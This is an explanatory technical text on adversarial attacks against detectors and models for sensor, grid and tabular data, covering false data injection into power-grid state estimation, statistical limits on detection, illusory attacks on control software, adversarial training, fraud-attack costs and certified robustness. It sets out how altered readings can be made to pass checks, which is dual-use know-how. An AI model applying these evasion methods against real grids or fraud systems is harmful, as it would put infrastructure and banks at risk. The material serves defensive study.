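For some checks, an attacker can work out in advance which changes the check will miss, so there is no need to search for them. The classic example is the electricity grid, where a control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings, a process called state estimation. Because there are more meters than unknowns, the readings can also be checked against one another.

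In the simplest version, the readings z and the state x are linked by

z = Hx + error

where H is a grid of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual, the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. It raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

As an example, two equally accurate meters measure the same power flow and both read 10. The best estimate of the flow is the average of the two readings. The cut-off τ is 1, which would cause false alarms about 5% of the time if each meter's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5.

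| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| 12 and 10 | 11 | +1 and −1 | 1.41 | Yes |
| 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.71 | No |

If an attacker raises one meter's reading by 2, this leaves a residual and sets off the alarm, but raising both readings by 2 leaves no residual, even though the estimate is then twice as far from the truth as when only one is raised.

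Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) drew attention to this weakness in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. They proved that, for any number of meters, if the original readings z pass the test, so do the readings z + Hc, for any error c in the state estimate. Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the grid's state really changed by c. The estimate therefore moves by c while the residual stays the same, so no cut-off can separate the false readings from genuine ones.

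The last row of the table shows a smaller weakness. The test has to tolerate ordinary meter errors, so it can also miss a small error that an attacker adds, even if that error doesn't fit the equations. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these errors but also cause more false alarms. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) analysed this case in a longer article with the same title.

They stress that such an attack would be difficult in practice. The attacker would need to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which normally only the control centre knows, and would have to alter readings from meters that are often in protected places. Experienced operators might also notice the attack. The analysis relies on the DC model, a linear approximation of the grid that becomes less accurate for large systems.

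Rule checks on tables have the same limitation, which is why the repaired loan application passed.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a reply to the 2009 paper, proves that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set contains just enough independent meter readings to determine the whole state.

With the two meters above, protecting one is enough. If the attacker can't change its reading of 10, raising the other by 2 sets off the alarm. Suppose instead that a line carrying 10 megawatts splits into branches carrying 6 and 4, with a meter on each of the three. Any two of these flows determine the third, so the defender has to protect two meters. If only the main line's meter were protected, the attacker could make the branch meters read 7 and 3, which still add up to 10. If any two are protected, a false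 reading on the third is inconsistent with them. Errors within the tolerance for ordinary meter noise would still pass.

The reply also considers ways to verify parts of the grid's state independently, which would limit the false states an attacker could get the control centre to accept.

Other researchers have tried to catch false readings by comparing them with past ones. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), Sayghe, Hu and colleagues point out that many of these statistical methods miss false data with the same distribution as historical readings. They report that machine-learning detectors have done better, but these can be attacked too. In published tests, attacks have misled anomaly detectors for industrial and sensor data. Work on such attacks includes *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors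 in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) and *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021).

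## Mathematical limits on detection

The power-grid test misses some false readings at any cut-off because they leave the same residual as genuine ones. There is also a statistical limit that applies to every possible test.

However complicated a test is, it flags some inputs and passes the rest, so its detection rate and false positive rate are the shares of altered and genuine data that it flags. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two shares that any choice of inputs can produce, so

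detection rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

The total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and altered data is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they never overlap. A test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1, a test with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of altered inputs.

Most tests fall short of this limit. Suppose an attack changes the mix of loan sizes that a bank receives:

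| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine applications | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Altered applications | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If a bank flags every application for a large loan, it flags 30% of the altered applications and 20% of the genuine ones. No other rule gives a gap larger than these 10 percentage points. The bank could lower its false positive rate to 1% by flagging one large loan in 20 at random, but it would catch only 1.5% of the altered applications. Catching 11% at the same false positive rate would require some feature that 11% of the altered applications have and only 1% of the genuine ones share.

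A detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the clean and adversarial distributions, even if the defender knows both distributions exactly. A detector's measured rates therefore give an estimated lower bound on that distance. Ma and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the PGD inputs to TimesFM with a false positive rate of 3.9%, so the distance for that attack was probably at least 0.95. An attacker who wants to evade every possible detector has to reduce this distance.

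### Why repetition helps the defender

Small differences add up if an attacker alters many records. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the Smooth Gradient Method applied to class probabilities, is convenient here because the divergences of independent records simply add. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

total variation distance ≤ √(divergence / 2)

Suppose the values in a column follow a bell curve, and an attack raises each one by 0.02 standard deviations. The divergence is 0.02² / 2 = 0.0002 per record. For batches in which every record is altered, the table shows the limit and what the best possible test would catch.

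| Records in the batch | Total divergence | Limit on the distance | Most a test could catch at 1% false positives | What the best test catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 2% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | no limit | 37% |
| 40,000 | 8 | 1 | no limit | 95% |

With 10,000 records, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits detection, because its upper bound on the total variation distance is at least 1, which is the most that distance can be. The best test still misses most of the altered batches.

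Mixing altered records with genuine ones makes the tampering harder to detect. If the attacker alters only one record in ten, the batch average moves a tenth as far, and the defender needs 100 times as many records for the same detection rate. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) reports that its statistical test still performed well on mixtures of benign and malicious inputs. But such a test flags the batch without identifying the altered records.

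The divergences add up like this only if the records are independent. Suppose the economy moves all genuine loan applications together, and the true average shifts from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the same scale. The best test of a month's 10,000 records then catches about 2.7% of altered batches instead of 37%, and collecting more records in the same month would barely help. Overlapping windows also contain less evidence than the same number of independent windows. If 10,000 windows of 96 hourly readings each start one hour apart, they contain only 10,095 different readings in total.

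Dependence can also help the defender. If an attacker replays one genuine machine trace 100 times, each copy looks normal by itself, but the repetition can reveal the attack because real machines don't repeat themselves exactly. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, make the same point about an attacker who fills a batch with copies of one adversarial input. For a sequence, the total divergence is the sum of each step's expected divergence given the earlier steps, so a test has to cover how readings depend on earlier ones as well as the individual readings.

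### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues build this kind of detectability into the attacker's problem. Their attacker feeds false observations to software that controls a machine, and tries to

minimise the expected reward subject to P(history under attack) = P(history without attack)

A history is the sequence of observations and actions, and the reward measures how well the software controls the machine. An attack that satisfies the condition exactly is a perfect illusory attack. The total variation distance is then zero, so any test based on the history flags attacked and normal runs equally often, no matter how long the runs are.

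A perfect attack needs some uncertainty to exploit. Suppose a valve is open on 70 days out of 100 and closed on 30, in random order, and the controller sees only a daily report. The attacker can report "open" on all 30 closed days and "closed" on 30 of the open days, chosen at random. The controller still receives 70 "open" reports, but 60 of the 100 reports are false. If the valve were always open, a single false report would reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise prove that some environments allow no perfect attack.

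For the cart that balances a pole, the attacker uses symmetry. The pole is equally likely to start leaning left or right, so the attacker gives the software a mirror image of the true starting position. The attacker then simulates how the mirrored cart would respond to the software's actions and feeds the result back to the software. The data the software receives describe a cart that behaves normally, but its actions push the real cart the wrong way.

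Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks against an automated detector that predicts each observation from the previous one and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. They set its false positive rate to about 3%. The table shows results for three of their four simulated machines. SA-MDP is the older attack that the volunteers also spotted easily.

| Machine | Reward, no attack | Reward, perfect illusory attack | Reward, SA-MDP | Perfect attacks flagged | SA-MDP attacks flagged |
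|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 500 | 30 | 9 | 3.1% | 99.7% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,205 | −1,387 | 3.6% | 97.7% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 2,595 | 6 | −1,644 | 3.3% | 97.1% |

The perfect attacks did a little less damage than SA-MDP on the first two machines and much less on the third, but the detector flagged them about as often as it flagged normal runs. But the attacker replaces every observation and has no perturbation budget, so the false observations can be far from the true ones.

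A relaxed version of the attack replaces the exact condition with a penalty for observations that don't follow normally from the previous one. The detector flagged only 3.7% to 4.9% of these runs on the same machines. But it checks each step separately and ignores any error below its cut-off. The relaxed attack leaves small errors, so a test that added them up over a long run might detect it more often.

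### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Total variation distance describes the data that one attack produces. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that a detector that can withstand every attack within a perturbation budget can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer for every change up to half that budget.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a genuine record x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The new classifier works like this:

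1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x to x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted point x′ first, but

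d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since x′ is also within ε of x, the detector labels it correctly too. The classifier therefore correctly classifies every altered version of x up to a distance of ε/2. On unaltered records, the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector.

An example with a single reading shows why the distance is halved. Suppose healthy pumps always read 10 and faulty ones 15, and the detector accepts only these two values. It is robust at a distance of 4, because no change of 4 or less turns one value into the other. The classifier then searches up to 2 away, half that distance.

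| Reading of 10 becomes | Detector | Search range | Accepted point | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accepts | none needed | 10 | Healthy |
| 12 | Rejects | 10 to 14 | 10 | Healthy |
| 13 | Rejects | 11 to 15 | 15 | Faulty (wrong) |

The detector can flag 13 as wrong, but the classifier can't recover the original from it. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

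He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently, so it also rejects genuine records near the classifier's decision boundary.

Neither proof rules out detection. If somebody built a classifier robust at ε/2, the construction in the second proof would turn it into a detector robust at ε. The classifier constructed in the first proof may also be far too slow to run, because searching for an accepted point near a photograph with thousands of values can be intractable.

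Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Existing evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If so, a detector that withstands every change of size ε should be about as surprising as a classifier that withstands every change of size ε/2.

### What 14 published detectors implied

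Tramèr used this comparison to check the claims made for 14 image detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a minimum for the share of images on which the detector was robust:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's ordinary error rate

One detector for small photographs had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and used a classifier with a 5% error rate, which gives at least 56%. The budget was an L2 distance of 4. At a distance of 2, the best robust classifier Tramèr knew of scored only 10%. These are some of the other results:

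| Images | Detector's budget | Detector's claimed accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | L2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Digits (MNIST) | L∞ of 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | L∞ of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | L∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

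The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any available at the time. Nine of these implied classifiers were ahead by at least 11 percentage points and three by only 2 to 7, though Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art.

The likely explanation is weak testing, since most of the papers used only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Carlini and Wagner had already broken several such detectors with adaptive attacks. One detector for handwritten digits supposedly withstood changes with an L2 size of 8.9, which couldn't have been right because that is more than the average distance from one digit image to the nearest image of a different digit.

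Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 implies that a detector with 39% at 8/255 exists. The best certified detector achieved 37%.

### Mixed columns and validity rules

The total variation limit applies to any table, because it depends only on how often each kind of row occurs. Violating validity constraints can increase the total variation distance between genuine and attacked data. If 30% of an attack's rows break a rule that every genuine row obeys, the distance is at least 0.3, and a rule check catches those rows without any false positives.

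Measuring the distance is harder because the number of possible rows grows rapidly with the number of columns, so a sample of 1,000 loans covers very few of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the same difficulty for illusory attacks. With a standard method for estimating distributions, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4 + d)) for N samples and d dimensions. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with 4 dimensions and 64 times as much with 20. It is therefore hard for a defender to calculate the limit for a real table, or for an attacker to show that an attack is undetectable.

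Tramèr's main proof carries over to data with both numerical and categorical columns if the distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Counting changed columns works, and so does adding the number of changed categories to the scaled changes in the numerical columns. The proof also holds under validity constraints, because the classifier rejects invalid points during its search and can still find the original row, which is always valid.

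The classifier might be practical on a small table. A search over 7 durations, 13 amounts and 3 loan purposes has only 273 combinations to try, but a table with 20 columns and five possible values in each has about 95 trillion.

Some ways of measuring a change don't satisfy the proof's conditions. Tramèr's example is an image patch measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. The length of an altered stretch in a time series doesn't satisfy them either. Changing only the first reading or only the tenth alters a stretch of one, but changing both alters a stretch of ten. Rules that allow changes in only one direction cause a different problem. If an attacker can add packets to a connection but not remove any, the search may reach a row that the attacker couldn't have produced from the original, and the detector may be wrong about that row.

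The result also gives little information about attacks that alter very few columns. The classifier is only guaranteed to withstand changes to half as many columns as the detector covers, so if the detector catches every change to a single column, the classifier isn't guaranteed to withstand even one altered column.

The reverse proof is less suited to tables because it relies on a point halfway between the original and the altered row. There's nothing halfway between "car" and "furniture", or between 24 months and 25 if durations must be whole numbers. A halfway row can also break a formula. A 4,000-mark loan over 40 months has instalments of 100 marks, and a 2,000-mark loan over 10 months has instalments of 200. The row halfway between them has 3,000 marks, 25 months and instalments of 150 instead of the correct 120.

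A simple version of the check that exposed the digit detector works on tabular data. Suppose two genuine applicants are within ε of each other, and one repaid while the other defaulted. A detector can be robust on at most one of them, because to be robust on the applicant who repaid, it must never accept the other as a defaulter, which is the correct label. The more such pairs a dataset contains, the lower the robust accuracy any detector can achieve at that distance.

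### Secrets and outside information

Both arguments assume that the defender has only the data that the attacker can alter. Suppose the valve example also includes a flow meter that the attacker can't reach. The false reports still have the right proportions, but they contradict the meter on 60 days in 100. The distance for reports and meter readings together is 0.6, so the defender can catch the attack on 60% of days without a false alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this idea on the cart by protecting part of what the software observes. The software learned to use the protected observations when it was trained against attacks, and protecting observations of the pole helped more than protecting those of the cart.

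*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence that transforms each input with a secret key before classifying it, while everything else about the system is public. Without the key, an attacker can't calculate the full model's gradient. But if genuine and altered inputs have the same distribution, a secret test can't distinguish them any better than a public one. A secret can get around the total variation limit only if it is used to mark genuine data. For example, a meter could attach a six-digit code that it calculates from each reading with a secret key. An attacker who changed a reading would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the new code.

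Tramèr's proof can fail even if the secret key leaves no trace. A detector may be safe only because attackers without the key can't find its mistakes. But the classifier constructed in the proof has access to the detector, so its search may find one of those mistakes and return the wrong label.

Gluch and Goldwasser allow the defender to keep secrets. In their model, the attacker sees the trained classifier f and submits a batch of inputs. The defender can use private information and fresh data to check the batch. They compare two kinds of defence:

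- Detection flags the batch if f makes too many mistakes on it.
- Mitigation either flags the batch or returns answers that are mostly correct.

For classification, they prove that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. A defender with a working detector can mitigate by returning f's answers together with the detector's flag. A defender with a working mitigation method can detect by comparing its answers with f's and flagging the batch if too many differ. If they differ on 30 inputs out of 100, for example, either f or the mitigation method has made at least 15 mistakes.

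This conversion is fast, unlike Tramèr's, and doesn't require a limit on the size of the change. But it doesn't provide a fast replacement for his slow classifier, which must answer every input, because a mitigation method can still refuse to answer some. The equivalence also fails for tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text, since two good models can give different answers to the same ordinary input. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this type for which mitigation is possible but detection isn't.

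Fresh data help the defender only if the attack doesn't transfer to models trained with them. Gluch and Goldwasser treat the defender's check as a second model, trained with data the attacker hasn't seen, and show that mitigation is impossible exactly when some attack on f also fools every such model. Experiments on tabular data suggest that transfer is often partial. On the loan data, for example, hiding TabPFN's context from the attacker prevented only part of the damage.

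## Defences that do not depend on spotting the altered data

A defender can also try to make attacks less effective without identifying the altered inputs. One way is to train the model to give the right answer on altered rows. Other defences limit what an attacker can change, or make the change cost the attacker more than they would gain from it.

### Adversarial training for tables

Adversarial training adds altered rows to the training data, together with their correct labels. For tables, it works like this:

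1. Train the model on genuine rows.
2. Attack the model, starting from some of the training rows, and keep only altered rows that obey the table's rules.
3. Add these rows to the training data with the labels of the originals.
4. Update the model and go back to step 2, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the defender tries to solve

minimise over θ: average of max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys every rule in Ω

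The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier. For example, the invented model approved a repaired application for 2,400 marks over 32 months, so training would add this row with the label "refuse", carried over from the original request for 4,000 marks. If the smaller loan is safe, the model learns to refuse a good customer.

*TabularBench* tested adversarial training on its five datasets. The table shows the percentage of phishing links or bad loans that a model still recognised under the CAA attack. The last two columns, calculated from the benchmark's precision and recall figures, show the percentage of legitimate links or good loans that the model flagged when there was no attack.

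| Dataset | Model | Recognised, ordinary training | Recognised, adversarial training | Wrongly flagged, ordinary training | Wrongly flagged, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 38 | 45 |
| Loans | RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 37 | 39 |
| Loans | STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 36 | 6 |
| Loans | TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 35 | 0 |
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 8.9 | 56.7 | 6 | 8 |
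| Phishing | STG | 58.0 | 90.0 | 9 | 22 |
| Phishing | TabNet | 11.0 | 91.8 | 5 | 59 |

RLN's result on the loans is the most impressive, because the model went from recognising no bad loans under attack to recognising 63%, while refusing hardly any more good borrowers. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing links is misleading because, after adversarial training, it also labelled 59% of legitimate links as phishing. A model that flags most links will naturally miss few phishing links, even under attack.

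On the loan data, adversarial training made TabNet approve everyone. Its overall accuracy without an attack rose from 65.6% to 79.9%, but only because about 80% of borrowers repay. STG's result on the same data contradicts the paper's claim that adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in every case.

The benchmark also added synthetic rows to the training data. The simplest method, Cutmix, takes half the columns from one row and half from another row of the same class. It gave the best results in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, more often than the complex generators. Unless the software repairs them, such rows can violate formulas that link columns, for example by combining one loan's amount with another's instalment.

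### Training on the wrong attack

A model may learn to resist only the kind of attack in its training data. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) retrained a neural network for loans on rows generated by one of two attacks, CPGD or MOEVA, then attacked it with both. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Training | CPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|
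| Ordinary | 9.9% | 97.5% |
| With CPGD rows | 8.8% | 94.9% |
| With MOEVA rows | 2.7% | 85.2% |

Training on rows generated by CPGD barely affected MOEVA's success, probably because MOEVA's search finds weaknesses that CPGD's gradient attack misses. In-context adversarial training also did little against MOEVA when it used only CAPGD rows.

MOEVA remained highly successful even against a model trained on rows that MOEVA had generated, although it needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84%, up from 12 before that training. The test was demanding because the attacker's perturbation budget was four times the one used in training. On botnet traffic, the same defence cut MOEVA's success rate from 100% to 0.8%.

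Training a model on rows that break the table's rules can also fail to protect it against altered rows that obey them. An attack that ignored the instalment formula might produce the invented loan of 2,800 marks with 34 payments of 40. Training on this row could make the model less likely to approve loans with very low instalments, but a rule check would reject the row anyway, and the model might still approve the valid application for 2,400 marks.

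Testing a trained model with attacks that break the data's rules is also unreliable. In *TabularBench*, robustness to such attacks tracked robustness to valid ones for only three of the five model designs, even after adversarial training with synthetic rows.

### Feedzai's fraud-detection study

Many columns in a fraud model are totals or counts that the bank calculates from a customer's history. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* that changing these columns directly can create values that no set of payments could produce. For example, an attack that raises a card's daily payment count from 5 to 12 would need seven more payments that day.

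The attack therefore changes only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, the time or the card, and then updates the columns calculated from those values. If a card's payments in the last hour total €1,200 and the attack cuts the current payment from €100 to €50, the total becomes €1,150. Changing the time of a payment is harder because it alters which other payments count towards the total, so the software estimates the new values with lookup tables and regression models.

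The dataset contained about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. In each round, the software took 5% of the fraudulent training payments, searched for changes that lowered their fraud scores, replaced the payments with the altered versions, and continued training a tree-based model. It then attacked a separate set of payments, and it stopped running new rounds when the results no longer improved.

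Melo and colleagues tested a fraud-detection model using partial AUC, which measures how well the model ranks fraud above honest payments while flagging at most 1% of the honest ones. They report that adversarial training prevents a drop of about 30% in this measure under moderate attacks, but lowers it by 4% to 7% when there is no attack. Under the strongest attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing.

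This trade-off is worthwhile only if enough of the fraud is adversarial. Partial AUC is an average over fraudulent payments, so a 4% to 7% loss on all of them is justified only if a moderate attack has altered at least 13% to 23% of them (4/30 to 7/30). The threshold is higher if the defended model also loses some performance under attack.

Feedzai sells fraud-detection software, and six of the paper's seven authors worked there when they did the research. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The test attacks also used the same kinds of changes as the training attacks, so the results are only weak evidence about fraudsters who make other kinds of changes.

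### When an attack costs more than it earns

Attack success rates usually count every successful change within the budget equally, even if no sensible attacker would pay for it. Another way to measure robustness is to ask whether the attack would be profitable:

expected profit = chance of success × value of the decision − cost of the change

Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost in points, which they describe as illustrative. A false network address costs 3 points, a false location 4, a new card number 33, and a completely different card 49. Suppose a point is worth €2 and each change below is certain to get a fraudulent payment approved.

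| Change | Cost | Profit on an €80 payment | Profit on a €500 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False network address and location | €14 | €66 | €486 |
| New card number | €66 | €14 | €434 |
| Completely different card | €98 | −€18 | €402 |

If only a different card can fool the model on the €80 payment, a fraudster who wants money has no reason to try, but the same weakness matters on the €500 payment. The chance of success also matters, because if a new card number worked only half the time, the fraudster would lose €26 on average on the €80 payment.

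Dyrmishi and colleagues call a column "fixed" if it can't change, such as blood group, or if it is too expensive for attackers to change. The second kind may stop being fixed if the decision becomes valuable enough to them.

An attacker's costs are hard to estimate and can change quickly. Stolen cards may become cheaper, and a fraudster who spends €1,000 finding a trick may reuse it on 1,000 payments, which brings the cost down to €1 per payment. Cost calculations also don't apply to someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't mind losing money.

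### Guarantees for tree models

Testing a model against attacks can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that there are none. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular row within a stated distance will alter the model's answer for that row.

This is easy to calculate for a single decision tree. Suppose a tree approves a loan only if the duration is at most 36 months and the amount is at most 5,000 marks. It refuses an applicant who wants 6,000 marks over 42 months. To get approval, the applicant must cut the duration by 6 months and the amount by 1,000 marks, which are changes of 0.06 and 0.05 on the earlier scales. The refusal is therefore guaranteed against any change with an L∞ distance below 0.06, or an L2 distance below

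√(0.06² + 0.05²) = 0.078

For random forests and boosted models, an exact check must consider which combinations of leaves (the end points of the trees) a single row can reach. A model with 100 trees of eight leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. Most can be ruled out because their leaves require contradictory values, but exact checks can still take too long on large models.

A faster method takes the worst score that each tree could give within the distance and adds these scores up. The result is safe but can be too pessimistic. Suppose a 40-month loan goes through two trees, and the model approves it if the total is above zero:

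| | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A: duration is at most 36 months | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Tree B: duration is over 44 months | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The total is −0.6, so the model refuses the loan. If the attacker can change the duration by 5 months, either tree could give +0.2, and the fast method calculates a possible total of +0.4. But no duration is both under 36 months and over 44, so the true maximum is −0.1 and the refusal is safe, although the fast method can't certify it.

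A guarantee that a model's answer will not change within a given distance still holds if it ignores the table's rules, because it covers every row within that distance, including all the valid ones. It does not show that the answer is right, since a model that refused every applicant would also never change its answer. As with detectors, similar applicants with different outcomes limit how many correct answers a tree model can guarantee, so guaranteeing answers over larger distances can reduce accuracy.

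Without a certificate, a defence has to be judged by testing it with attacks, which might miss weaknesses. When Simonetto retrained a random forest loan model on altered rows, the success rate of the MOEVA attack fell from 41.5% to 3.9%. A better attack might succeed more often, and a certificate would put an upper bound on how often.

### Protecting data at the source

The defender can also make false data harder to submit. None of the following measures requires a better model.

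| Defence | Attacks it stops | Attacks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The meter signs each reading with a secret key | Changes made after signing | A false value entered before signing, or a stolen key |
| An independent sensor measures the same thing | A false reading from one sensor | Matching false readings from both, or errors within the tolerance |
| The bank compares the application with a second record | A false income that differs from the tax record | False values in both records, or in a field with no second record |
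| The system limits which fields a user may edit | Changes to the bank's own columns, such as payment history | Changes to fields that the user has to supply |

A signature proves where a reading came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. If someone holds a heater against a thermometer, the thermometer will sign a reading that is too high. The signature should also cover the time of the reading, or an attacker could send an old reading again.

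A second record helps only if it is independent. If an applicant gives the same false salary to two lenders, comparing the lenders' records will not reveal it.

Even when editing is limited, an attacker may still be able to change enough values to affect the model's decision. In *TabularBench*'s botnet data, the attacker can change 432 of 756 columns. A loan applicant must also be free to choose the amount and duration, and those two values were enough to get the invented application approved.

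### Adversarially trained detectors for electricity demand

Signatures and extra meters don't help if the attacker changes the electricity use itself. Madabhushi and Dewri, in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, consider attackers who take over devices such as water heaters and switch them on together to destabilise the grid. The meters then report the true consumption. (The paper estimates that 600,000 thermostats, each controlling two 1-kilowatt air conditioners, could shift up to 35 gigawatts, but these figures give only 1.2.)

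Their detector predicts a household's consumption from the previous 60 readings and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. But the predictions soon adapt to an attack. When 12 kilowatts of extra load lasted for three hours, the simplest model came to predict the higher level, so the error shrank and the alarm stopped.

Madabhushi and Dewri taught a model not to follow sudden jumps by changing the last reading in 5% of its training inputs by 4 to 13 kilowatts and keeping the true next reading as the correct answer. They chose the direction of each change using versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD.

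The table shows the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, in per cent, for one household. MLP is a simple neural network, and CNN-LSTM combines the recurrent LSTM with a convolutional network.

| Model | Ordinary training | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 55.3 / 48.4 | 98.6 / 5.0 | 98.5 / 5.1 | 98.6 / 4.6 |
| LSTM | 51.4 / 44.1 | 95.1 / 12.2 | 45.2 / 18.7 | 55.7 / 38.7 |
| CNN-LSTM | 96.4 / 5.9 | 96.1 / 5.3 | 96.2 / 5.3 | 96.3 / 5.3 |

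Adversarial training improved the simplest model from little better than guessing to one of the best. It barely affected CNN-LSTM, which already performed well, and BIM training lowered LSTM's detection rate. Results for a Mexican and a Norwegian household followed the same pattern.

The MLP improved about as much when the changes to its training data were random. Its gains therefore seem to come from training on data with sudden jumps, not from using attack methods to choose them.

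The test attacks were also very different from small, optimised perturbations. They added 1–100 kilowatts to 5–100% of the readings, and many of these loads are far more than a home could use. When the load rose gradually instead, the FGSM-trained MLP's detection rate fell from 98.6% to 79.6%.

The false alarm rates in the table may be understated for a household that isn't under attack. The cut-off for the MLP was the 80th percentile of the scores on validation data, so about a fifth of ordinary readings should exceed it, or 288 a day with one reading per minute. The lower rates in the table come from data that contain attacks. The score divides each error by the average error so far, so large errors during attacks probably raise that average and lower the scores of ordinary readings.

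Madabhushi and Dewri also found that the models tended to predict too little after adversarial training, and warn that genuine surges could cause false alarms. An electric car draws about 7 kilowatts, within the range that the models learned not to follow, so a family that buys one might set off the alarm whenever the car charges.
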